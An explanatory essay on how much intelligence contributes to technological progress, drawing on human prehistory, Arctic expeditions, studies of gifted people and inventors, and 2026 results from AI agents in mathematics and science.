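Early members of our species had large brains but nothing like modern technology. People at Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, whom *An economic model and evidence of the evolution of human intelligence* dates to around 315,000 years ago, already had brain volumes within today's range. *The evolution of modern human brain shape* reports the same for *Homo sapiens* fossils from 300,000 years ago. But *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa* notes that the Jebel Irhoud braincases were long rather than round like those of people today. The present shape appeared between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago, according to *The evolution of modern human brain organization*.

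*Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) reports that brains began a sustained increase in size about two million years ago, but the number of steps it took to make a stone tool hardly rose until about 600,000 years ago.

| Years ago | Change |
|---|---|
| 2,000,000 | Brains begin a sustained increase |
| 600,000 | Toolmaking begins to involve more steps |
| 300,000 | Brain size is within today's range |
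| 100,000–35,000 | Brains reach their present shape |
| 60,000–50,000 | People spread from Africa into Asia |
| about 11,000 | Farming begins |
| about 5,000 | Writing begins |
| about 250 | Industrialisation begins |

People with brains of about the present size therefore lived without farming for some 96% of their history, and without industry for more than 99.9% of it. Brain size can't explain the recent acceleration, because brains have become slightly smaller since the end of the last ice age.

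One objection is that brains of the same size may have worked less well 300,000 years ago. The later change in shape makes this plausible, and archaeologists can't measure mental ability from a skull. But this probably explains only the earlier part of the delay. People had reached Australia by 45,000 years ago, and the descendants of those settlers learn mathematics as readily as anyone else when they have the same schooling. The simplest explanation is that the ancestors they share with Europeans could have learned it too, tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

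Climate may explain part of the wait. *Evolutionary Thinking in Microeconomic Models* mentions the idea that the relatively stable climate of the past 11,700 years favoured accumulated knowledge, because what people learned from their grandparents stayed useful. People in several parts of the world took up farming independently after the ice age ended, which fits this explanation. If the weather before then changed too much for farming to be worthwhile, foragers could not have removed that bottleneck by being clever.

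The long delay is strong evidence that a human brain is not enough to produce advanced technology quickly in every setting. It is much weaker evidence that greater ability would have made little difference. Suppose industry required a thousand times as much knowledge as people had 300,000 years ago, and knowledge grew by a constant percentage each year. That growth would have been 0.0023% a year, or about 0.06% in 25 years, which nobody would have noticed. If slightly abler people had raised the rate by a tenth, industry would have begun about 27,000 years earlier. The actual growth rate rose as knowledge accumulated, but the example shows how ability could have had a large effect in the long run with almost no visible effect in one lifetime.

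### Franklin's men on King William Island

In 1845 the British naval officer Sir John Franklin set out to find the Northwest Passage, a sea route around the top of North America. Boyd and colleagues describe his expedition as the best equipped in the history of British polar exploration. Its two ships carried 129 men, a large library and enough food for three years.

Ice trapped the ships near King William Island in 1846 and did not release them the next summer. Franklin died in June 1847. In April 1848 the 105 survivors abandoned the ships and set off on foot, hauling boats and supplies. All of them died, mostly from starvation and scurvy, and lead from their tinned food may have made things worse. The Netsilik had lived in the area for almost a thousand years, and their name for the island's main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat".

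The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the same island, starting in 1903. He went looking for the Netsilik, who taught him to sew clothes from skins, catch seals and handle sled dogs. His crew survived and completed the first voyage through the passage.

Boyd and colleagues conclude that intelligence alone is not enough, since Franklin's men had the same ability to improvise as the Inuit and about two years to use it. This seems right, but lack of knowledge was not the only difference. Franklin's expedition was far larger than Amundsen's party of seven or the small groups in which the Netsilik hunted. Boyd and colleagues call the wider region unproductive even by Arctic standards, and a hundred skilled seal hunters might have gone hungry there if they had all stayed in one place. At least while their food lasted, Franklin's men also had good reason to save their strength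 and wait for the ice to melt, so they may have spent little of those two years trying to learn Arctic skills.

Amundsen still needed ability to succeed. He had to recognise that the Netsilik knew things he didn't, and then learn difficult skills from people whose language he hardly knew. If Boyd and colleagues are right, this kind of intelligence matters most.

### Lost techniques in Tasmania

People can also lose knowledge that their ancestors had. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, and its few thousand inhabitants had no known contact with outsiders until European ships arrived. Boyd and colleagues report that the Tasmanians' toolkit gradually became simpler. Archaeologists find bone tools and fish bones in older Tasmanian sites but very few from about the last three thousand years. Wallace mentions that early voyagers were surprised to see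 Tasmanians wearing only a kangaroo skin over their shoulders, despite the island's cold, wet winters.

In 2004 Joseph Henrich argued that these losses harmed the Tasmanians and resulted from their small population. Most pupils end up slightly less skilled than their teacher, and a small population has fewer people who surpass their teacher and give others something better to copy. On this account, a technique can disappear without anybody becoming less intelligent.

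Other researchers doubt both that the changes harmed the Tasmanians and that Henrich identified the cause. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that the complexity of foragers' tools depends mainly on their environment and way of life, and that Tasmanian tools were adequate for theirs. Bone points may have been most useful for sewing warm skins during the ice age. Giving up fish may also have been sensible if seals and shellfish provided more fat for the same effort. If people drop a technique because it is no longer worth the effort, they have not lost knowledge in Henrich's sense, and archaeologists can rarely tell from an excavation why people stopped using it.

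The Polar Inuit provide better evidence. After an epidemic, they lost their kayaks, bows and fish spears. They remembered that such tools existed but couldn't make them, and they went without fish spears although their streams were full of Arctic char. They were eager to take the tools up again, which shows that they had not abandoned them as useless.

### How knowledge changes the payoff of ability

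All these cases compare people who differed in knowledge rather than intelligence. Franklin's officers were presumably about as intelligent as the Netsilik, and the Polar Inuit of 1850 as intelligent as their grandparents. The comparisons therefore show how much knowledge matters when intelligence stays the same. To find out how much intelligence matters, a researcher would need to compare people who had the same knowledge but differed in intelligence. Franklin's expedition can't provide that comparison because everyone on it died.

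A simple calculation shows how ability and learning from others could interact. Suppose survival in the Arctic requires ten techniques. A stranded sailor has a 50% chance of working out each one in time, and a more able sailor has a 60% chance. Either may already have learned some of the ten from the Netsilik.

| Techniques already learned | Sailor's chance of survival | Abler sailor's chance | Gain from ability, in percentage points |
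|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5 |
| 5 | 3% | 8% | 5 |
| 8 | 25% | 36% | 11 |
| 9 | 50% | 60% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The same difference in ability helps a sailor who has learned eight techniques about twenty times as much as it helps one who has learned none. It doesn't help a sailor who has learned all ten, because he has no problem left to solve. The table's figures also depend on every technique being essential. If seal hunting alone could keep a man alive, ability would help more at the start.

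Science and engineering differ from this example because new knowledge usually brings new problems within reach. Even the most able person could not have designed a better steam engine before steam engines existed. Someone who understands metals, pressure and heat has many more ways to use a good idea, and printed drawings let others use it too. As long as such problems keep appearing, the benefit of ability should grow with the stock of knowledge and tools. Engineers have a much larger stock than foragers had, so a small benefit among foragers does not imply a small one among engineers. How much engineers benefit depends on how many of their remaining problems can be solved by thought and how many have to wait for an experiment or a new material.

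## Careers of highly able people

Researchers can estimate how much scientists and engineers gain from intelligence by testing young people and counting what they produce decades later. In *The IQ threshold hypothesis*, Stewart-Williams argues that achievement keeps rising above an IQ of about 120, contrary to a popular belief. If it stopped rising there, about one person in eleven would already be past the point where more intelligence helps, which would be a good reason to doubt that an even more intelligent machine would achieve more.

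### Gifted children in middle age

The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which began in the United States in the 1970s, gave 13-year-olds a college entrance test. Very able children get almost everything right on an ordinary school test, so a harder test better shows how their abilities differ.

*Life paths and accomplishments of mathematically precocious males and females* (Lubinski, Benbow and Kell, 2014) reports on 1,037 males and 613 females about four decades after they scored in the top 1% for mathematical reasoning. By then 4.1% had tenure at a major research university, 2.3% were top executives at well-known companies and 2.4% were lawyers at major firms or organisations, far more than in the general population. A 2015 post of the same title on the blog Statistical Modeling, by someone who was in the study at the age of 11, quotes their combined output as 85 books, 7,572 refereed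 articles and 681 patents, an average of 4.6 articles and 0.4 patents per person.

These results are consistent with a threshold at an IQ of 120, because everyone in the top 1% is well above it and most people are below it. Comparing people within the top 1% is a better test, and Stewart-Williams uses the study's data to do this. By middle age, participants who had scored in the top quarter of the group on a single test at 13 had earned more doctorates, published more and held more patents than those in the bottom quarter, although even the bottom quarter had outscored 99% of children their age.

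Evidence from even higher scorers is harder to interpret. In *When lightning strikes twice*, Makel et al. (2016) followed 259 people whom a similar programme at Duke University had identified as about one in 10,000. By age 40, 37% had doctorates, 9% held patents and 4.3% had tenure at research-intensive universities. The tenure rate was hardly higher than the 4.1% in the much less selective group, but this does not establish a plateau. The Duke group was about ten years younger, and only 11 of its members had tenure, so the underlying rate could easily be anywhere from 2.4% to 7.5%.

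### Olympiad scores and later mathematics

The International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for small national teams of school pupils, who attempt six problems over two days for up to 42 points. Almost all of them would be among the best mathematicians of their age in any ordinary school, so the contest is a good place to look for a level above which more ability brings no further benefit.

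*Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaule, 2020) compared the scores of about 4,700 International Mathematical Olympiad participants from 1981 to 2000 with their later careers. Each additional point was associated with 2.6% more publications in mathematics and 4.5% more citations. If those percentages hold across the scale, a participant who scored ten points higher than another would on average have about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Since citations rose faster than publications, higher scorers seem to have written more papers and more influential ones.

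Enthusiasm may explain part of this relationship. A pupil who loves mathematics will practise more for the contest and is more likely to become a mathematician, whatever her ability. But two days of problems are a noisy measure of ability, which would make the relationship look weaker than it is.

Participants born in low-income countries produced 34% fewer publications and received 56% fewer citations than equally talented participants born in rich countries. At the rates above, these gaps are equivalent to losing about 16 points for publications and 19 for citations. A talented pupil gets more from her ability if she also has teachers, colleagues and a university post, just as a sailor gets more from his if he has learned most of the Arctic techniques.

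Early contests also predict later work in subjects other than mathematics. *Finding Young Einsteins*, by Agarwal, Gaule and Jiang, describes teenage science competitions as a powerful signal of scientific talent.

### Who becomes an inventor

In *Parental Education and Invention* (2023), Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues linked European patent records to 1.45 million Finns born from the 1950s to 1981. By 2013, 9,844 of them (about 0.7%) had become inventors, with an average of 3.2 patents each. For many of the men, the researchers also had scores from the intelligence test that Finnish conscripts take at about 20.

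Terviö (2023), in *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation*, summarises evidence that the share of inventors rises all the way up the scale of ability test scores. Among men with the highest score in the visuospatial part of the test, which asks them to complete patterns, about 7% were inventors, compared with less than 1% of men below the median.

A constant return to intelligence can produce this curve, even though it looks like an accelerating one. Suppose a man's inventiveness depends partly on his test score and partly on everything else, such as persistence, schooling and luck. Both parts follow bell curves, and inventiveness correlates with the score at 0.4. He gets a patent if his inventiveness passes a fixed line, set so that 1.2% of men get one, as in Finland. In the last column of the table, the line is set so that half of all men pass it.

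| Test score, in standard deviations above average | Chance of passing a line that 1.2% pass | Chance of passing a line that half pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.7% | 50% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 67% |
| 2 | 5.6% | 81% |
| 3 | 12% | 90% |

Each step up in score adds the same amount to average inventiveness. The chance of a rare achievement rises faster at higher scores, while the chance of a common one levels off, only because the two have different thresholds. Researchers studying patents and researchers studying driving test passes could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the returns to intelligence while measuring the same underlying effect. The Finnish figures are good evidence that ability still matters near the top, but they don't show that it matters more there.

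Test scores also leave most of invention unexplained, since 93% of the men with the highest score never held a patent. One reason is family background. In both Finland and the United States, children of the highest-earning parents are about ten times as likely to become inventors as children of the lowest-earning parents. In Finland, much of this association disappears once Aghion and colleagues account for the parents' education.

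Educated parents might simply pass on genes for ability, so Aghion and colleagues looked for differences in parents' education that were unrelated to ability. They used distance to the nearest university, because people who grow up near one are more likely to get a degree, and Finland opened several new universities while these parents were young. They estimate that having a parent with a master's degree raised a child's chance of becoming an inventor by about 3.3 percentage points, which is large compared with the average chance of 0.7%. The estimate applies only to families in which distance decided whether a parent got the degree. It was broadly similar for the men whose test scores they had. A school reform in the 1970s that put all children in the same comprehensive schools weakened the effect.

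Finnish men were also eight times as likely as women to be inventors (about 1.2% versus 0.15%). Men and women hardly differ in average intelligence, so most of this gap must come from something else, such as which subjects they studied and which jobs they got.

Bell and colleagues (2019) found a similar pattern in the United States by linking patents to tax records and school test scores. Children who did well in mathematics at about age eight were more likely to become inventors, but these scores explained less than a third of the gap in invention rates between children from richer and poorer families. Aghion and colleagues also list race, sex and childhood neighbourhood among the influences that Bell and colleagues identified.

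Family background biases estimates of the technological return to intelligence both upward and downward. Able children tend to have educated parents, so comparing high scorers with low scorers attributes some of the parents' influence to ability. But many able children never get the chance to do research, and because they file no patents, the estimates understate how useful ability is to someone with a good start.

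### Test scores of the highest earners

*The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners* (Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that the link between ability and pay has a ceiling. The study compared the conscription test scores of 59,387 Swedish men with their wages over 11 years centred on age 40. Wages and scores were strongly related overall, but above about €60,000 a year the average score levelled off at one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners scored slightly worse than the men just below them in pay.

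Terviö repeated the analysis in Finland, with similar tests, the same ages and 336,000 men in his strictest sample. The two countries' curves look much the same for the lower 90% of earners. In the top tenth, the Finnish curve gets steeper instead of flattening.

| Position in Finnish earnings | Average position in test scores |
|---|---|
| 80th percentile | 60th percentile |
| 90th percentile | 68th percentile |
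| Top 1% | 80th percentile |

In Sweden, the share of men in the highest of the nine score groups fell steeply among the top few per cent of earners, but in Finland it rose to 29% in the top 1%. The steep rise in Finland is probably real, because the Finnish statistics replace the very highest wages with a single typical value, which should have made the rise look smaller.

Bratsberg, Rogeberg and Terviö (2024) then added Norway in *Steeper at the Top*. They found almost the same pattern in both countries, using data on more than 350,000 men from each. Men in the top 1% of earnings scored about one standard deviation above median earners, who scored half a standard deviation above the bottom 1%. Some high scorers earned very little, but almost no very low scorers were among the top earners.

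Nobody has explained why the Swedish result differs. Terviö suggests that Swedish top earners may take more of their income as capital gains, or may have taken the test less seriously at 18, but he finds neither explanation convincing. *IQ & Income*, by the blogger persistentruminator, suggests that the Swedish men were at an earlier stage of their careers, but this can't account for the main result, which covers roughly ages 35 to 45, as the Finnish one does. The Swedish top 1% contains only about 590 men, so chance may explain the small dip at the very top, but it is a poor explanation for a plateau across the whole top tenth. The results from the other two countries conflict with the plateau and come from much larger samples, so it looks more like a peculiarity of the Swedish data than a general rule.

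Intelligence could still raise earnings even if the plateau is real. Keuschnigg and colleagues measured the average ability of people with a given wage, whereas the return to intelligence is about the average wage of people with a given ability. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 men are unusually able, and that 30% of them get good jobs, compared with 10% of the others. There are then 120 men in good jobs, of whom 30 are unusually able. If one in 30 of the men in good jobs then becomes rich through luck, that makes four rich men on average, one of them unusually able. A quarter of the rich are unusually able, the same share as in the good jobs, so ability has reached a plateau. But an unusually able man is still three times as likely to become rich as one of the other men.

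Luck can even make average ability decline at the highest levels of success. Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* describes a model by Denrell and Liu in which each success makes the next more likely. Extremely skilled people are rare and succeed often anyway, so early luck adds little to their record. Moderately skilled people are far more common, and the luckiest of them make up most of those at the top.

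Terviö also found that average earnings in Finland rose with test scores across the whole range, and somewhat faster among the highest scorers.

### Why pay, patents and discoveries follow different curves

Pay measures only part of the private return to ability, sometimes a very small part. *On the Returns to Invention within Firms* (Aghion, Akcigit and colleagues) reports that Finnish inventors collect only 8% of the total private return from their inventions, while entrepreneurs get more than 44% and blue-collar workers about 26%. An engineer whose ideas transform a company may therefore earn only slightly more than a colleague whose ideas don't work.

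Pay can also change without any change in ability. Wages in finance rose sharply over several decades, but *Since You're So Rich, You Must* (Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg, 2018) found no evidence in Swedish records that talent in finance had improved. People also choose careers for reasons other than money. If the ablest mathematicians prefer universities to banks, they will be missing from the top 1% of earners, however much their ability is worth to science. Linköping University (2023) notes that differences in prestige between jobs such as accountant, doctor and professor were also unrelated to cognitive ability, so prestige can't be used to tell where the ablest people went.

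Patents are a more direct measure of output, although a patent on a slightly better bottle cap counts as much as one on a new kind of engine. Citations help to distinguish minor inventions from important ones. The Finnish inventors' patents received an average of 4.3 citations within five years. But theorems cannot be patented, and companies keep some of their best methods secret, so patents are better evidence about engineers than about scientists.

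Most of the credit for a scientific discovery goes to whoever makes it first. If a chemist finds a reaction in March that a slightly less able rival would have found in April, her publication record includes the whole discovery, even though she made it available only a month sooner. Counting papers and prizes can therefore exaggerate the social return to being slightly better than everyone else.

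Some of the return to high ability can appear in other people's records, because able people make their colleagues more productive. Aghion and colleagues cite research on 112 scientists who died early, which compared their coauthors' work before and after the deaths. It gave the first convincing evidence that working with such people helps others produce new ideas.

### Children and output in the same country

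Anthropologists have had to look for the fitness return in samples of a few dozen foragers, but Swedish conscription records show both the fitness and technological returns in one large population. Kolk and Barclay (2019), in *Cognitive ability and fertility among Swedish men born 1951–1967*, linked the test scores of 779,146 men to their numbers of children. Men in the lowest of nine score groups had 1.41 children on average, while every group above the median had between 1.87 and 1.89. Comparing brothers, which removes most differences in family background, gave a gap of 0.56 children between the lowest group and the median, but only 0.09 between the median and the highest. Both returns therefore rise with scores at the bottom of the scale, but above the middle the number of children hardly changes, while Swedish wages keep rising well above the median. In Finland, the share of inventors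 rose at least sevenfold between the lower half and the highest scorers. A nearly flat fitness return can thus coexist with a substantial technological return. The comparison can't show what the fitness return was for foragers, because it is limited to men in a rich country with contraception, and poor health may explain much of the childlessness among the lowest scorers.

### How far the data reach

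The conscription tests are too coarse to identify the most able people. In Sweden, the highest group contains everyone with an IQ above 126, or about one man in 25, so it would include both a competent engineer and the best mathematician in the country. The Nordic records can therefore show whether greater ability still helps at about that level, but evidence about higher levels has to come from the precocious youth study, the Duke group and the Olympiad.

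Samples of highly able people cover a narrow range of ability, which weakens correlations even if ability matters just as much as it does in the whole population. Scores within the top 1% of a bell curve are only about a third as spread out as scores in the whole population, so a population correlation of 0.4, like the one in the inventor example, would fall to about 0.13. A study of a few dozen eminent scientists could easily find no relationship, and this might be mistaken for evidence that intelligence stops mattering once someone is clever enough to do science. The same problem affects studies of any profession that selects people by examination.

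Selection can also hide the benefits of intelligence. Suppose a laboratory hires people who are either very clever or very hard-working. The cleverest people it hires will tend to be less hard-working than the rest, because they didn't need to work hard to get in. Intelligence could then look useless within the laboratory, even though both qualities help everyone who has them. Studies that start with children avoid this mistake because they include people who never became scientists. Their weakness is that a gifted child who becomes a good judge or a contented schoolteacher is counted as having produced no science.

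Scientific output is also heavy-tailed, with a few people producing a large share of it. Participants in the precocious youth study published 7,572 articles, an average of 4.6 each, but only about 68 of the 1,650 had tenure at a major research university. If those 68 had written 100 articles each, they would account for 90% of the total, and the other participants would average less than half an article. In a group as small as Duke's 259, one exceptionally productive person could change the average noticeably. Averages also count every article equally, although one that opens a new field may be worth more than ten ordinary ones.

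A score reached by one person in 10,000 is about 3.7 standard deviations above average, and few people score higher than that. Within this range, output continues to rise with scores, so there is no ceiling at an IQ of 120, as the threshold hypothesis claims. But the people in these studies differed in ability while having much the same working hours, equipment and lifespans. We therefore can't tell from their careers how much bottlenecks such as slow experiments would hold back someone far more able than any human, or how many problems such a person could solve that no living mathematician can.

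## AI systems in mathematics, science and AI research

In 2026 AI systems proved theorems that no mathematician had managed to prove, which is direct evidence of what ability beyond the human range can achieve. The gains have been much smaller in laboratory science and open-ended AI research. Much of the difference comes from how easily someone can check an answer.

Suppose that each attempt at a problem has a chance p of success. The chance that at least one of N independent attempts succeeds is:

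- 1 − (1 − p)^N

If a system has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, then 10,000 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A more able system with a 1 in 1,000 chance needs only 1,000 attempts to do as well. Running more copies of a system can therefore make up for lower ability, provided that its chance of success isn't zero and that someone can find the correct answer among thousands of wrong ones. A computer can do this quickly for proofs written in a formal language. But a laboratory that takes a month to check each answer would need 833 years to check 10,000. In that case extra copies add almost nothing, and better judgement about what to test helps far more.

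### Two results from 2026

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and engineers use them to design aircraft. For about 90 years, mathematicians had tried to find out whether the equations can break down, with the fluid's speed growing without limit in a finite time after a smooth start. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute made this question one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that the equations can break down. In the solution, a smooth outside force acts on a fluid that starts at rest. A vortex forms and spirals inwards, stretching and speeding up as it shrinks, while its energy stays finite.

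OpenAI set groups of AI agents to work on all the open Millennium problems on 1 September 2026, after its researchers heard a rumour that someone had solved two of them. Each agent was a copy of a new internal model that could run code and exchange messages with the rest of its group. For the Navier–Stokes problem, some groups tried to prove that fluid flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they don't. OpenAI also gave the agents easier problems, including a similar question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction. Nearly 100 agents solved the Euler problem, for a fluid with no outside force acting on it, in about 50 hours.

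OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged different groups of agents to try different approaches, collected the most useful ideas from each and passed them on. Partway through, they switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model. The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. A weaker model, GPT-6 Astra, took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

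The second result is about finding the cheapest set of cables that connects every town, given a list of possible cables between towns and their prices. Computer scientists call this set a minimum spanning tree. For decades they looked for a method that always finds it in linear time, which means that a list twice as long takes only twice as much work. In 1995 David Karger, Philip Klein and Robert Tarjan found a method that makes random choices and takes linear time on average. In 2000 Bernard Chazelle found one that uses no randomness and exceeds linear time only by a factor that stays below five for any list that could exist in practice.

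On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song closed the remaining gap with a linear-time method that uses no randomness. They wrote that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's model 6.2 Astra. Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the work. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson says such use of AI has become standard in his field.

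In October 2026 OpenAI published an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, no fast algorithm can find even slightly better approximations than the standard ones. In November a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, was found with AI.

The two results are strong evidence that better reasoning produces more theorems, but weak evidence that it produces better machines. Chazelle's method already ran in nearly linear time, so the new one may not save engineers any time. Real fluids can't move infinitely fast, so the Navier–Stokes proof identifies a situation in which the equations stop describing them, which doesn't by itself help engineers design better wings.

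### Better reasoning, more copies and speed

An AI system can outperform people by reasoning better, working faster or running many copies at once. Only better reasoning counts towards the technological return to intelligence, since a developer can get more speed and more copies by buying computing power.

| | Euler | Navier–Stokes |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | nearly 100 | about 10,000 |
| Time | about 50 hours | about 88 hours |
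| Total agent-hours | about 5,000 | up to 880,000 |
| Equivalent in 2,000-hour working years | 2.5 | up to 440 |

The agents produced about 130 billion tokens (fragments of text) while working on Navier–Stokes. If 10,000 agents contributed equally over 88 hours, each wrote about 41 tokens a second. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 1,800 words a minute, or twelve times the usual speed of speech. A single agent writing at that speed would have needed a century to produce as much text. The number of copies therefore reduced the time far more than the speed of each one did, although extra copies can't shorten the steps in a long proof that depend on earlier steps.

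The Euler result is better evidence of good reasoning. Even if each agent did twelve times as much per hour as a mathematician, the agents' total work would equal about 30 years of one mathematician's work. Mathematicians had already spent far longer on the problem. The minimum spanning tree paper supports the same conclusion, because its three authors used a model that OpenAI sells to the public.

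The agents had advantages other than reasoning. They could read a stored copy of the internet, including what mathematicians had already written about fluids, much as Amundsen could learn from the Netsilik. The rumour had also suggested to OpenAI that a solution was within reach. OpenAI kept identical copies from all making the same mistakes by giving groups different starting points and then sharing their best ideas.

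It is disputed how much the agents relied on other people's ideas. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Scientific American, Buckmaster alleges that rumours of their method had reached OpenAI before it prompted its model. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's unpublished work, but it can't rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped improve its models.

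Nobody outside OpenAI can tell precisely how much each change contributed to the result, because OpenAI changed the model, the number of agents and the information available to them during the same few days. Its account doesn't include a run with as many copies of a weaker model, or one with fewer copies of the same model. Those two runs would show how much of the result came from the model's ability and how much from the number of copies.

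The effort was expensive but within reach of a large company. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI executives said it cost "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens the agents produced across all the problems would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra. Navier–Stokes would account for about $6.5 million of that, enough to employ 40 mathematicians for a year at $160,000 each.

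### Ideas waiting for a test

Scientists who work with cells or materials can't check an idea by running a program overnight. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) studied how much AI helps scientists, using 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialised scientific models and a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. The surveyed scientists reported that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research.

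Someone who does 40 hours' work in 33 hours is about 21% faster. That would be a large gain across all of science, but the figure relies on scientists' own estimates. In a 2025 trial by METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models have improved a lot since then, but people may still misjudge how much time they save. Campus Technology's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) points out that scientists also spend some of the time they save checking what the models produce.

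About 41% of the scientists said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages such as physical experiments and validation. If a laboratory can test ten hypotheses a month, and AI increases the number its scientists think of from ten to fifteen, then after a year they will have 60 untested hypotheses and will have run no more experiments than before. They can still benefit by testing the best ten of every fifteen, but only if they or their AI systems can identify those ten.

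Scientists mostly use general-purpose chatbots for work that doesn't need a laboratory. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's messages. In a survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field.

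Specialised models can sometimes replace experiments. AlphaFold 2, from Google DeepMind, predicts a protein's shape from its genetic sequence. Finding that shape used to take months of laboratory work. The model could learn to do this because biologists had spent decades measuring the shapes of other proteins. In a field without such measurements, an equally capable system would have needed someone to make them first.

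### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI advice helps people do physical experiments. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with very little laboratory experience, and gave them up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Half could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could also use the best mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Nobody taught the participants how to use the equipment or told them which materials they needed.

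The main measure was whether a participant completed three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Four of the 77 participants with AI completed all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

Too few people in either group succeeded for the trial to rule out a large benefit or a large harm. The 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. The results for intermediate steps are more informative. People with AI did better on 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In the cell-growing task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The difference in success rates fell just short of statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI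 made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but their range of 0.74 to 2.62 is also consistent with no benefit.

The models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and reagents, so although participants with AI sent in their first orders for materials sooner, they were no more likely to order the right ones. Better models could fix such errors. They might help less with handling a pipette or keeping cells free of contamination, and participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

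The participants had also taken a test of nonverbal reasoning, so the trial provides some evidence about whether intelligence helps people with laboratory work. Among those without AI, people with higher scores were significantly more likely to grow cells successfully. The association was about as strong among those with AI, but it was not statistically significant in that group. Reasoning ability therefore seems to have helped even in a task that depends partly on manual skill. Hong and colleagues examined many such associations, so this one could be due to chance.

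### Amodei's marginal returns to intelligence

In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed that people discuss the "marginal returns to intelligence". An extra factory worker adds little without a machine to use, and Amodei suggested asking, in the same way, how much more an activity would achieve with a little more intelligence and what else it would need.

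He listed five kinds of bottleneck:

- the speed of the outside world, since cells divide and animals grow at their own pace
- the need for data, as in particle physics, where theorists have plenty of ideas but too few measurements to choose between them
- intrinsic complexity, since nobody can predict a chaotic system very far ahead
- constraints from humans, such as laws, clinical trials and people's unwillingness to change their habits
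- physical laws, which nobody can break

Very few of these limits apply to mathematics. Mathematicians don't need measurements, volunteers or permission, and a proof checker runs as fast as its computer allows. The successes of 2026 are therefore what one would expect from Amodei's account, but they are a poor guide to medicine, where all five limits apply.

A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law shows how strongly a bottleneck can reduce the marginal return. If thinking takes up a fraction f of a project's time, and AI makes the thinking k times as fast, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of:

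- 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

| Share of the time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

In the first row, nearly all the benefit comes from the first tenfold increase in speed. The limit comes from the half of the project that involves no thinking, though someone who saw only that row might mistake it for a natural ceiling on intelligence.

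The calculation also assumes that better thinking leaves the rest of the project unchanged. About nine in ten drugs that enter clinical trials never reach patients. If a more intelligent system could choose drugs well enough to double the success rate to one in five, companies would need half as many trials for each new medicine, although each trial would take just as long. Amodei expected intelligence to find ways around many bottlenecks like this, given time. He gave the example of CRISPR, a method of editing genes. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial DNA that led to it, but they took another 25 years to realise what they could do with that DNA, even though no experiment was holding them back for most of that time.

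He still expected bottlenecks to cancel most of the benefit of the added intelligence. He imagined millions of copies of a system more able than Nobel prizewinners, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person, and predicted that they would speed up biology only about tenfold, making 50 to 100 years of advances in 5 to 10 years. Codreanu and colleagues' survey can't test this forecast, because the scientists were describing assistants rather than systems that ran whole laboratories.

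### AI agents as AI researchers

AI research falls between mathematics and biology in how easily ideas can be tested. Its experiments run on computers, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow, but the experiments can use a lot of computing power and don't always show whether an idea is good. Some parts of the work, such as making a program run faster, are easy to check, while others depend on judgement.

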